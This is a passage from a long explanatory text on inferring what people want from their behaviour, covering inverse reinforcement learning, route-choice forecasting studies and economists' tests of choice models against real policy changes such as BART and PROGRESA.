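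- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Any program that explains the behaviour can also produce π by running its planner on its reward. Given π, each of the three contrived explanations takes only a few extra lines to write, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. A realistic account of a person should be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture and argue for it from the variety of human biases. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is the shortest.

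They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as simple as the original. A person who pursues a reward R well looks exactly like a person who pursues −R as badly as possible.

### Predicting behaviour is easier than finding values

Much of this ambiguity does not affect forecasts. In the recorded setting, all of these explanations predict the same choices. If the forecaster reverses both the planner and the reward, the reversals also cancel on every new map, so the forecast stays the same. But the reversal matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the walker, because maximising −R would give her the worst possible result.

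The three contrived explanations are effectively behavioural clones, as useless in the south as a table of turns recorded in the north. A forecaster with records from several districts has a reason to prefer a real planner, because a table of turns grows with every district, while a program that takes a map and a few weights stays the same length. Simplicity can therefore help the forecaster choose a good predictor, even though it can't show which part of that predictor is the reward.

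The division between planner and reward affects a forecast when a change acts on only one of them. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model that treats the habit as a preference will predict well how much she smokes tomorrow, but it will also predict that she ignores a free course on quitting. A model that includes temptation allows for her signing up. Similarly, a satnav would correct the delivery driver's beliefs about back lanes but would not remove a real dislike of them.

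Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and a forecaster can write such assumptions into the model.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how agents plan. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar settings, and either that it plans fairly well or that the observer knows its reward in some tasks. Their simulated agents moved on 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were naive or sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each of these six types also had a noisy version. The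 researchers trained a neural network on up to 8,000 examples to learn how the agents planned, then used it to infer rewards.

Averaged over the twelve agents, a network that learned from tasks with known rewards inferred new rewards well enough to earn 89.5 per cent of the maximum. The same kind of network earned 67.0 per cent when trained to imitate an optimal planner and 79.7 per cent when trained to imitate a softmax planner, so learning the planner helped. But with an optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than the networks, and the researchers judged that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from learning the biases. The exact algorithm depended heavily on its assumption about the agent, and earned only 8.7 per cent with the noisy version of the same agent.

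The researchers also predicted the agents' actions in a new setting, after moving the walls and leaving the rewards in place. For the optimal agent, the two measures of success gave very different rankings.

| Planner used by Shah and colleagues | Share of possible reward earned | Actions predicted after the walls moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 87.3% | 61.3% |
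| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network started near optimal, then fitted jointly with the rewards | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network fitted jointly with the rewards from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The reward learned with the network that predicted best was almost useless without that network. Perhaps it stored the agent's goals in a form that only this network could use. The exact algorithm recovered the reward best but predicted worst. Ties between equally good actions made high accuracy difficult for every method. The 2.6 per cent figure needs some caution because the researchers report exactly the same value for all twelve agents, which is odd. But a variant that also started from scratch and adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn lost reward on average, yet still predicted about as well as the networks that started near optimal.

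### How wrong can the planner be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far an agent can depart from the assumed planner before the fitted reward is wrong. By their first test, the fitted reward is acceptable if it has the same best policies as the true reward in the recorded setting. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error, but a softmax model passes as long as the agent takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact frequencies. This guarantee doesn't cover the tempted walker, because at the shop door she usually picks the option she values less.

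Skalse and Abate's stricter test is whether the fitted reward ranks all policies correctly. On this test, softmax and maximum-entropy models tolerate only a wrong noise level. On either test, none of the standard planners tolerates a wrong transition rule or discount factor. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose that factor rather arbitrarily.

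Both tests are pass-or-fail, so a slightly wrong reward can fail just as a badly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct transition rule to give nearly correct policies, but left the question open. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

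A large error in the reward need not produce a large error in the forecast, because the forecaster uses the same wrong model in the new setting. Suppose a map overstates every driving time by a fifth, so the fitted weight on minutes is a sixth too low. If the map of the new area has the same fault, the two errors cancel and the forecast is unaffected. If that map is accurate, the model will underestimate how much the driver minds each minute there. A forecaster should therefore ask whether an error will recur before asking how large it is.

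A bias can also help a forecaster who models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole regardless of what the two nearby rewards are worth, so its moves don't show which reward it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

### Planning with limited effort

Softmax choice treats mistakes as random slips, but many mistakes happen because planning is hard. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a plan only until it has examined a limited number of states. This number, its search budget, varies at random. The agent then carries out a partial plan towards a promising state, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. During the search, it picks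 the next state to examine with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ).

Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and γ measures how random the search is (it is not a discount factor).

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, an agent wants a blue gem that lies behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, before collecting two other keys it needs, and gets stuck. Under softmax choice, this mistake is an unlikely accident. An agent with a small search budget makes it naturally, because opening the nearer door looks like progress. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a model of such an agent to infer goals, and report that it beat a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation.

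A model that attributes mistakes to random slips and one that attributes them to limited planning can fit the same records but give different forecasts for a place where planning is harder. Suppose the delivery driver can think about eight junctions ahead. If few northern trips are longer than that, her routes there look nearly perfect, and a softmax model fitted to them has very little noise. It therefore also forecasts nearly perfect routes in the southern district, which has trips of thirty junctions and a river with two bridges. A model with a search budget forecasts that, until she knows the district, she will often drive straight towards an address and be blocked by the river.

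## How well have forecasts of routes done on unseen roads, destinations and cities?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated agents, so the researchers knew exactly how each agent planned. Nobody knows exactly how real drivers plan. Several groups have large collections of recorded trips, but they usually test a model on trips picked at random from the same collection. Those trips come from the same city as the rest, and often from the same drivers. A *test by setting* is harder because it leaves whole settings out of the fitting data, such as all trips to certain destinations or in certain cities.

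### New trips on familiar roads

Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over three months. They fitted a maximum-entropy model called PROCAB to 80 per cent of the trips and tested it on the rest. The model assumes that all the drivers judge routes in the same way, based on the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns along the way. How they judge a route can vary with the time of day and with reports of accidents, congestion and closures.

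In the first test, the model was given the driver's destination and predicted the next turn. PROCAB correctly predicted 93.2 per cent of 55,725 turns at junctions with more than one way on, or 91.0 per cent without the time of day and the traffic reports. Random guessing would have got 46.4 per cent right. The rival methods were Markov models, which predict a turn from what drivers did at the same junction in the past. The best of them, which also used the driver's last few roads, was right 86.2 per cent of the time, so PROCAB made about half as many errors. PROCAB also gave the turn that the driver took a higher probability, typically 82 per cent, compared with 73 per cent under the best Markov models.

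Another Markov model also used the destination, which made its predictions worse. Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into squares and counted only past trips that had ended in the same square. With one square for the whole city, which ignores the destination, the model was right 85.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.1 per cent with 10,000 squares and 59.3 per cent with four million. Smaller squares describe the destination more precisely but leave fewer past trips to count, and often none. A planner avoids this problem because it doesn't need past trips to the same place.

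The second test was to predict a whole route from its start and destination.

| Method | Distance predicted correctly | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| PROCAB | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The fastest-route method uses only the lengths and speeds of roads and learns nothing from the drivers, yet it predicted their routes much better than the record of their turns did. Even a planner with a crude reward can therefore be more useful than a record when most pairs of start and destination are new. Learning the costs from the drivers raised the share of nearly correct routes by another 17 percentage points. This gain is plausible because people often don't take the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues cite a study of 102 drivers in which only 35 per cent of trips followed a commercial planner's fastest route.

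But all the test trips took place in the city where the model had learned its costs. The model also had a separate cost for every road segment, to account for things the measured features leave out, such as a bad surface or an awkward junction. A penalty in the fitting kept these costs from growing too large. Like the segment corrections in the Google Maps system, these costs don't exist for a new road. Ziebart and colleagues did not compare PROCAB with a version that had no segment costs, so we can't tell how much of the 17 points would remain on unfamiliar streets.

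Both tests also gave the model the destination, which a forecaster often doesn't know. Ziebart and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to infer the destination from the first part of a trip. After a tenth of the trip, PROCAB's estimate was on average 6.7 kilometres from the true destination, against 7.7 for the best version of a method designed for this task and 9.3 for the best Markov model. After nine tenths, the best PROCAB estimate was still 3.1 kilometres off. The estimates started from a prior about where taxis usually go from each part of the city, which was learned from past trips. In a new city, the forecaster would need another source for this prior.

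*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* offers a way to estimate how much segment costs contribute. It used trips from a two-week period, fitting rewards to trips from some days and testing them on trips from others. The roads were again familiar, but there were far more test routes, 10 million in all. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned costs to 49.6 per cent with learned rewards, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller area, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent. The relative gain also varied by city, from 3 per cent in Sydney to 43 per cent in Kyoto.

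In nine cities, the researchers compared models with and without a separate correction for each road segment.

| Costs used to choose the route | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned from measured features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned from measured features, with segment corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% |

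For driving, the full model beat the hand-tuned costs by 7.6 points, and the model without segment corrections beat them by 3.5. So a little under half of the gain came from features that someone could also measure on a new road. The share was about the same for two-wheelers. This part of the gain might be smaller on new roads, because the researchers measured it on roads in the training data. Segment costs may have contributed a larger or smaller share of PROCAB's gain, since its data and measure of success were different.

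All the Google Maps trips came from people using the app for directions, who are probably easier to predict than other travellers. The app shows them congestion and unfamiliar streets, so the usual assumption that travellers know the map is nearly true for them. It also suggests a route, and some people follow it. A driver who navigates from memory in a district she barely knows could behave differently.

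### Destinations kept out of the training data

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, left whole destinations out of the data used to fit their models. They used six days of taxi trips from a part of Shanghai with 318 junctions and 712 road links. They removed trips of fewer than 15 links, because about 80 per cent of drivers on those trips took the shortest path and all the models did about equally well on them. This left 24,470 trips.

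Their main model adapts Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Both the reward and the policy are neural networks, and both can depend on the destination. Zhao and Liang compared it with five other models:

- a standard travel model that chooses among the five shortest routes
- the same model with a neural network in place of its linear formula
- recursive logit, the economists' road-by-road planner, with fixed costs for road features
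- a behavioural clone
- a policy that also learns by trying to fool a classifier, but without recovering a reward

In an ordinary test with randomly chosen trips, the adversarial model predicted best. After training on 10,000 trips, its average *edit distance* was 0.228, so turning a predicted route into a real one would take about 23 changes per hundred links. This measure is fairly generous because, when drivers had taken several routes between the same two points, Zhao and Liang compared the prediction only with the closest one.

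The adversarial model was also the most accurate on destinations missing from the training data. With only 100 training trips it was already more accurate than the older travel models, and with 1,000 its lead grew. Increasing the number to 10,000 added little. The clone was far less accurate than the adversarial model with 100 or 1,000 trips, but about as accurate with 10,000. The policy without a reward also needed more data and remained less accurate.

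This result may be weaker support than it appears for the view that a reward generalises to new destinations from less data than a record of actions does, because the adversarial model forecasts with a policy network that picks each turn directly instead of solving a planning problem. The network's inputs include the length of the shortest path from the current link to the destination, the number of turns on that path and the types of road along it. A standard algorithm computes these from the map beforehand, so much of the planning is done before the network makes its first prediction. When Zhao and Liang removed these inputs, the edit distance in the ordinary test rose to 0.829, and many simulated trips went in circles and never arrived.

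The clone's network received the same information, so it was very different from a table of turns, which may explain how it could catch up. In this comparison, learning a reward helped to train a good policy from little data. The comparison does not test whether a reward fitted on one map predicts better than a clone when a planner uses it on another map.

Recursive logit is closer to such a planner, because it computes the value of every road separately for each destination. But it predicted less well than the adversarial model, and in the ordinary test it was slightly worse than even the model that chose among five routes. Zhao and Liang suggest that this is partly because it gives a road the same penalty wherever the driver is going. Drivers may avoid a small street at the start of a trip but accept it near the end. They may also prefer roads that point towards their destination, as the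 walkers in Boston and San Francisco did. A planner with fixed penalties does not capture these habits, even if it finds the best route under those penalties.

The new destinations were also not very different from those in the training data. Of the 712 links in the area, 664 were the destination of at least one trip, so a destination missing from the training data was probably close to one in it. Drivers heading elsewhere had used most of the roads leading to it. This is the mildest kind of novelty, like a new warehouse in the northern district for the delivery driver.

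Zhao and Liang also simulated a road closure. They chose two places between which taxis had made 59 trips by 12 different routes, removed one link from the map, and recomputed the inputs without retraining the models. The predicted routes changed in a sensible way, but the link had never closed, so there were no trips to compare the predictions with. Zhao and Liang acknowledge this and leave new road networks and new cities to future research.

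### Rewards moved from one city to another

The Google Maps researchers tested their regional rewards from Barcelona, Enschede, Nottingham, Strasbourg and Syracuse in one another's regions. The reward from elsewhere was less accurate than the local one in eighteen of the twenty combinations. The two exceptions were the Nottingham and Strasbourg rewards, which did slightly better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2.5 per cent across all twenty combinations, and the largest loss was 9.1 per cent, when the Barcelona reward was used in Syracuse.

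These losses are mostly small compared with the 15.9 per cent that learned rewards gained over hand-tuned costs worldwide. A reward from another city would therefore probably be better than hand-tuned costs in many places, but it would be hard to know beforehand where it would fail. Moving a reward from Barcelona to Syracuse led to a loss of 9.1 per cent, while moving one from Syracuse to Barcelona led to a loss of only 0.2 per cent. One possible reason is that the roads of some cities vary more, so that travellers' choices there reveal more of the weights. If Barcelona had few roads of a type common in Syracuse, its data would provide little evidence of how people feel about them.

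In this test, the travellers changed along with the roads. People in Syracuse may want different things from people in Barcelona, in which case a reward learned in one city will be wrong in the other even if each traveller's preferences are stable. The losses between cities may therefore be too pessimistic for the delivery driver, who keeps her preferences when she moves south. They may also be too optimistic, because she would not know the southern streets, whereas the app's users had directions.

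### Simulated drivers that practise in the new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated drivers can adapt to a new city without recorded trips from it. It uses recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, cut into nine-second scenes. In that time, a driver may change lanes, follow a bend or give way, but doesn't choose a route across town. The simulated drivers are also told where they are supposed to go. The study is therefore about how people drive along a road, and only the map has the same role as in a route forecast.

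The NOMAD method starts with a behavioural clone of drivers in the first city. For the second city, it needs a map of the lanes, the speed limits and the density of traffic. A simple program places cars on this map and gives each a goal. The simulated cars share one policy, which improves by trial and error as they drive among one another for about a billion steps in total. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty for departing from the original clone keeps the policy's driving similar to people's.

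This further training is a form of re-planning, with the same reward on a new map. It replaces the backward pass through a street map, which would be impractical with dozens of moving cars. But Wang and colleagues wrote the reward themselves rather than inferring it from behaviour, so their results are evidence about whether re-planning helps and provide little evidence about whether an inferred reward would still work on a new map.

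The main test moved simulated drivers from Boston, where traffic keeps to the right, to Singapore, where it keeps to the left. Wang and colleagues measured how often a car came within two metres of its goal during the nine seconds. They also scored each policy's realism by comparing features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other cars with those of real drivers in the same scenes.

| Simulated driver in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism |
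|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19% | 0.61 |
| Clone from Boston, unadapted | 42% | 0.68 |
| Clone trained on 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD, adapted from Boston | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Replay of real drivers' moves | 88% | 0.81 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover the best versions of the policy that Wang and colleagues saved during training. The version that reached its goal most often was slightly less realistic than the others.

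For a forecaster, realism matters more than success. The replay of real drivers reached the goal in only 88 per cent of scenes, because the simulator allows a limited set of moves and so reproduces human driving imperfectly. Reaching the goal 94 per cent of the time therefore doesn't make a policy closer to human driving. The unadapted clone scored about 0.13 below the replay on realism, and adaptation closed 61 to 72 per cent of that gap. This is a large improvement, but a high realism score means only that the driving looks human overall, not that a particular driver would have made the predicted moves.

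Adaptation also helped drivers from Singapore in Boston, reducing the share of scenes in which they failed to reach the goal from 63.3 per cent to 13.6 per cent. In one scene, an unadapted car kept to the left, as in Singapore, and hit an oncoming car head-on, while all the adapted cars kept to the right and reached the goal. NOMAD also clearly outperformed the unadapted clone when Wang and colleagues moved drivers from Singapore to Pittsburgh.

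Two further experiments help to explain the gain. In the first, the Boston clone practised in Boston and then drove in Singapore without further training. It did better than the clone that had not practised, but much worse than one that had practised on the Singapore map, so most of the improvement depended on practising in the new streets. In the second, a policy with no human data practised in Singapore from scratch. It reached nearly all its goals and was more realistic than either clone, but less realistic than NOMAD, mainly because its speeds and accelerations were less human. The reward and the map therefore explain much of how people drive in a new place, and recordings from elsewhere explain some of the rest.

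NOMAD did use a little information from traffic in the new city. The map had no posted speed limits, so Wang and colleagues estimated them from the fastest starting speed recorded on each stretch. They also estimated traffic density from recorded scenes. The policy could not learn from either figure how a person steers or gives way, and a forecaster could get the limits from road signs and the density from traffic sensors. Moderate errors in the density hardly changed the results.

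### What success on new destinations leaves open

Tran and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2026 and concluded that there is still limited evidence on how well the methods transfer between road networks or predict responses to real interventions, such as a toll or a closure. They found stronger evidence that the methods can plan on very large networks, learn rewards that depend on context and use incomplete recordings. Evidence on whole days of travel, including where people go and how long they stay, is more limited than evidence on routes. Some studies have generated realistic daily schedules, but none has yet shown that the rewards behind them would stay the same after a major change in land use or access.

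Which claim a good result supports depends on the test. Accuracy on randomly chosen trips measures how well the model predicts the same population on the same network. To measure how well it generalises, the forecaster has to test it on a different population, period or place. To check whether it has recovered what people want, the forecaster needs an intervention, or simulated data with known preferences. Zhao and Liang's test on new destinations therefore shows generalisation within one small network.

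A reward can predict trips to new destinations well and still fail in another city, because it may partly reflect local conditions, such as the opportunities and congestion that Tran and colleagues mention. A traveller may detour round a toll road because she dislikes paying, or only because she has to drop a child at school by a certain time.

Suppose the delivery driver behaves as if the northern toll bridge took six minutes longer than the map says. Perhaps she would drive two extra minutes to save each pound of the £3 toll. Or perhaps she doesn't mind the toll, but the booths always have a six-minute queue that the map leaves out. If each minute lowers her reward by one unit and the noise in her choices is 2, the two explanations give the following chances that she takes the bridge.

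| Trip | She minds the toll | She minds the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Known northern destination, bridge saves 8 minutes | 73% | 73% |
| New northern destination, bridge saves 5 minutes | 38% | 38% |
| First trip again, after the toll doubles | 12% | 73% |
| Another city, same toll and no queue, bridge saves 8 minutes | 73% | 98% |

(The third row assumes that the queue stays as long as before. In practice a higher toll would probably shorten it, which would make the bridge more attractive to a driver who minds only the queue.)

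If the employer tested the model on hundreds of new northern addresses and every forecast was accurate, that would show that the six minutes are about right for that bridge under present conditions. It would not show how much of the six minutes is due to the toll and how much to the queue. Forecasts for a higher toll or another city depend on that split. To find it, the forecaster needs trips on which the toll and the queue vary separately, such as early-morning trips, when the toll is the same but nobody is waiting.

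## How well have forecasts of responses to new policies and services done?

When a city opens a railway, or a firm offers its older staff a bonus to retire, people face conditions that the old data do not cover. Economists have compared forecasts with outcomes in several such cases. Their models predicted well when the change altered only the pay or cost of familiar options, but less well when it added an option nobody had used or when the outcome depended on how firms competed.

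### A railway that nobody had used

In the early 1970s, Daniel McFadden wanted to know whether his models of choice could forecast demand for a means of transport that did not yet exist. Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, was due to open soon. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of all work trips. His own model predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

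*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes a softmax model fitted to the choices of 771 commuters before BART was available. They could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to one. The value of each option depended on its cost, travel time and features of the household, such as the number of cars per driver. A minute of walking lowered an option's value by the same amount as 2.7 minutes on a bus.

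Train then used the model to predict the choices of 635 commuters after BART opened. They could also reach a station on foot, by bus or by car.

| Share of work trips | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast, no walking to BART | Actual, without those who walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Shared car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
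| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

To get the well-known figures, shown on the right, Train removed the four people who had walked to BART from the sample and removed walking to BART from everyone else's options. Nobody could have known to leave out that option before the railway opened. With all the options included, the model overestimated BART's share by about 80 per cent, and its forecast was closer to the official one than to the actual share.

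The figures on the right are still informative, because under softmax choice, removing one option leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, as it did when the council closed a road on the small street map. The comparison shows that the model predicted the use of BART by people who came by bus or car quite well. But the near-perfect match was partly luck. In a paper in *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (Brown, 1978), McFadden pointed out that it was closer than the standard errors would lead one to expect. For people who drove to BART, the standard error was 2.4 percentage points, so even a correct model would come within 0.2 points of the outcome only about 7 per cent of the time.

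On average, the model assigned a probability of 54 per cent to the option each commuter took in the new setting, compared with 56 per cent for commuters in the original data. Guessing from the overall shares would have given 42 per cent. The model therefore lost little accuracy in the new setting, although a formal test rejected the hypothesis that it fully explained the new data.

### Why a new option is harder than a new price

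If the bus company raises its fares, a forecaster can enter the new fare and run the model again. The fitted weight on money covers the change, and everything else about the bus stays the same. For a new railway, the forecaster can work out fares and journey times from the plans, but the model also needs a constant for each option, which represents the average effect of everything the model doesn't measure, such as comfort, crime and reliability. Forecasters estimate this constant from how often people choose the option, which they could not do for BART before it opened.

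The researchers therefore gave driving to BART the same constant as driving to a bus, and gave the other two ways of using BART the same constant as walking to a bus. This was a bad guess for people who walked to BART. When Train refitted the model with data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus.

The model predicted odds of walking to BART of about 1 to 12, but the actual odds were about 1 to 158. As a rough estimate that treats all commuters as alike, the missing constant is −ln(158/12.3), or about −2.55, which is equivalent to 37 extra minutes of walking a day.

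It remains unclear what put people off. Many BART stations were surrounded by car parks, which are unpleasant to walk through, so Train tested whether people minded a minute of walking to BART more than a minute of walking to a bus. He found no significant difference for walking, waiting or riding. But only about 43 people in the sample used BART, so these tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. McFadden later said that his group had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

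The researchers also got the setting wrong. They took the 1975 walking times to buses from a computer model of the 1980 network, and removed the bus lines that did not yet exist but kept the short walks. As a result, the average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed. This probably explains why the model predicted too much bus travel, and a perfect description of commuters' preferences would not have prevented that error.

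McFadden's long-term aim was to do without the constants. He thought people care about what a journey is like, not whether it is called a bus or a train, so a model with enough features could describe any new mode. Models are still far from that aim. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model* (2024) found that predictions became much worse when the model gave travel features the same weights for every mode. Separate weights for buses and trains worked better because they could account for differences that the features missed, but a forecaster can't fit such weights for a mode that doesn't exist yet.

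In the same study, a model that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the original period better but did not clearly predict better, so a forecaster can't choose between models by fit alone.

One way to fill the gap is to ask people to choose between hypothetical options. McFadden writes that economists have learned to describe new products in carefully designed surveys of this kind. Forecasters can use the answers to estimate a constant for a service before anyone has used it, though people may not do what they say they would.

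### Red buses and blue buses

Softmax choice causes another problem when a new option closely resembles an old one. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. We would expect half the commuters to go on driving and the rest to split evenly between the buses. But the softmax rule keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers at one to one, so it gives each option a third of the commuters, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus.

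Economists call this property *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. It follows from assuming that the hidden influences on each option are unrelated. That assumption fails here because a commuter's dislike of crowded buses applies to buses of both colours.

*Nested logit* corrects this by grouping similar options. If a single bus has value V, two identical buses together have the value

λ log(exp(V/λ) + exp(V/λ)) = V + λ log 2.

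The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how independent the unobserved influences on the two buses are. If driving also has value V, the share of commuters who drive is 1/(1 + 2^λ).

| | Driving | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, λ = 1 (ordinary softmax) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, λ = 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| After, λ close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

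To estimate λ, the forecaster needs records of people choosing between similar options. Data from a town with only red buses don't include such choices, so the forecaster has to take λ from elsewhere or assume a value.

The error also shrinks when the model includes more of the differences between people. In McFadden's example, half the shoppers choose an eastern mall over the town centre 95 per cent of the time, and the other half choose the centre 95 per cent of the time. A developer then builds an identical mall to the north. The centre should keep its 50 per cent share. A softmax model that treats all shoppers alike predicts 33 per cent, but one that treats the two groups separately predicts 2.6 per cent for the first group and 90.5 per cent for the second, or 46.5 per cent overall.

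The red-bus problem might have affected the BART forecast, because three of the seven travel options were new and resembled the buses. Train tried two models in which travellers first choose between driving, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. These models overestimated the total use of public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the ordinary model. Train concluded that the red-bus problem was not the main cause of the error, but the better model removed about two fifths of the error, which is more than his conclusion suggests.

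### A temporary offer to retire

These difficulties don't arise when a policy changes the terms of a familiar choice. In *Three Models of Retirement*, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1990) studied employees of a large firm that temporarily offered extra benefits to those who retired early. Lumsdaine and colleagues stress that employees had not anticipated the offer. Everyone could already retire, so the forecaster needed to know only how people would respond to better terms.

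Two models of employees who plan ahead predicted retirements under the temporary offer considerably better than a *probit*, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

An example shows why planning matters here. Suppose retiring this year is worth £100,000 to an employee and waiting until next year is worth £101,000, so she waits. If the firm adds a permanent bonus of £10,000, she can collect it in either year and still waits. If the bonus is available only this year, retiring now is worth £110,000 and waiting is still worth £101,000, so she retires. A regression that uses only this year's pension can't distinguish the two bonuses. A modeller could add the loss from waiting as an input, but calculating that loss is part of the planning.

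The two planning models differ in how they assume employees think about the future. In the *option value* model, the employee works out the expected value of retiring at each future date and compares the highest of these with the value of retiring now. In the *dynamic programming* model, she also takes into account that she will learn more before she decides.

Suppose retiring now is worth 101 to a worker. Next year her job will turn out to be worth either 120 or 80, with equal probability, and she could retire then instead for 98. The option value model predicts that she retires now, because 101 is more than both 98 and the average job value of 100. The dynamic programming model allows for her keeping the good job but leaving the bad one. Waiting is then worth the average of 120 and 98, or 109, so this model predicts that she stays.

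Dynamic programming matched the employees' behaviour no better than the simpler rule, although it is the more rational method. In the Google Maps study, too, a simplified planner predicted routes slightly better than the full softmax planner. A forecaster needs a planner that looks ahead roughly as people do, which may not be the one that plans best.

### A school subsidy that families had not yet received

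Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing those villages with the rest. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used this comparison to test a model of parents' decisions about having children and sending them to school. They fitted the model to families in the comparison villages and to families in the programme villages before the programme began, none of whom had received a subsidy.

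The model could still predict the effect of a subsidy because children who go to school give up wages. Suppose parents earn 1,000 pesos a month and their child could earn 300. If the government pays 100 pesos for attending school, the family has 1,100 pesos when the child attends and 1,300 when the child works. A family without a subsidy faces the same choice if the parents earn 1,100 and the child could earn 200. In general, a subsidy s has the same effect on the family's budget as raising the parents' income by s and lowering the child's wage by s. The forecaster can therefore use differences in wages to predict the subsidy's effect, just as Marschak's monopolist's response to costs could be used to predict its response to a tax.

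The predicted effects tracked those measured in the experiment. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to held-back families would have been, because the random choice of villages gave a measurement that did not depend on the model. The test also checked an assumption that could easily have been wrong, since parents might treat a government grant differently from wages, for example because PROGRESA paid mothers. Children with low wages might also live in villages with worse schools, which would distort the comparison between families.

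Todd and Wolpin also used the model to search for a better subsidy and found a payment schedule that should increase schooling by more at a similar cost. The experiment could not confirm this because no village had received those payments, so the result depends on the model remaining accurate under a further change to the subsidy.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the same experiment differently. They included families who received grants in the data used to fit their model, so they could draw on responses to the grant itself and rely less on wages. This should help with forecasts of other grants, but the experiment no longer provides a clean test of the model, because the model was fitted to families' responses to the programme.

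### Teachers paid by attendance

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2010; final version 2012) tested a model of teachers' work in rural India. In 57 of 113 schools, chosen at random, dated photographs recorded whether the teacher came each day, and pay depended on attendance. Teachers were absent 42 per cent of the time in the comparison schools and 21 per cent in the schools with cameras.

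The pay did not rise evenly with each day of attendance, so a teacher had to plan. Suppose a teacher receives a fixed amount for up to ten days a month and 50 rupees for each day after that. With two days left in the month, a teacher who has attended nine times earns nothing extra for coming today, but doing so lets her earn 50 rupees tomorrow. A teacher who has attended four times can't reach the eleventh day and has no financial reason to come. A model based only on today's pay would predict the same behaviour for both.

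Duflo and colleagues fitted a model in which teachers take the rest of the month into account. An earlier version of their paper, *Monitoring Works*, reports two tests on teachers outside the fitting data. The model accurately predicted attendance in the comparison schools, where pay did not depend on attendance, and in a group with a different pay rule. The second test is closer to what an employer needs, since employers usually want to compare several pay rules before choosing one.

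The first test also helps explain the experiment's results. The schools with cameras differed from the others in both monitoring and pay. If changing only the pay in a model reproduces the whole difference in results, the cameras probably had little effect of their own. This conclusion is less certain than the forecast, because an effect of the cameras could have offset an error in the model.

### When other firms respond

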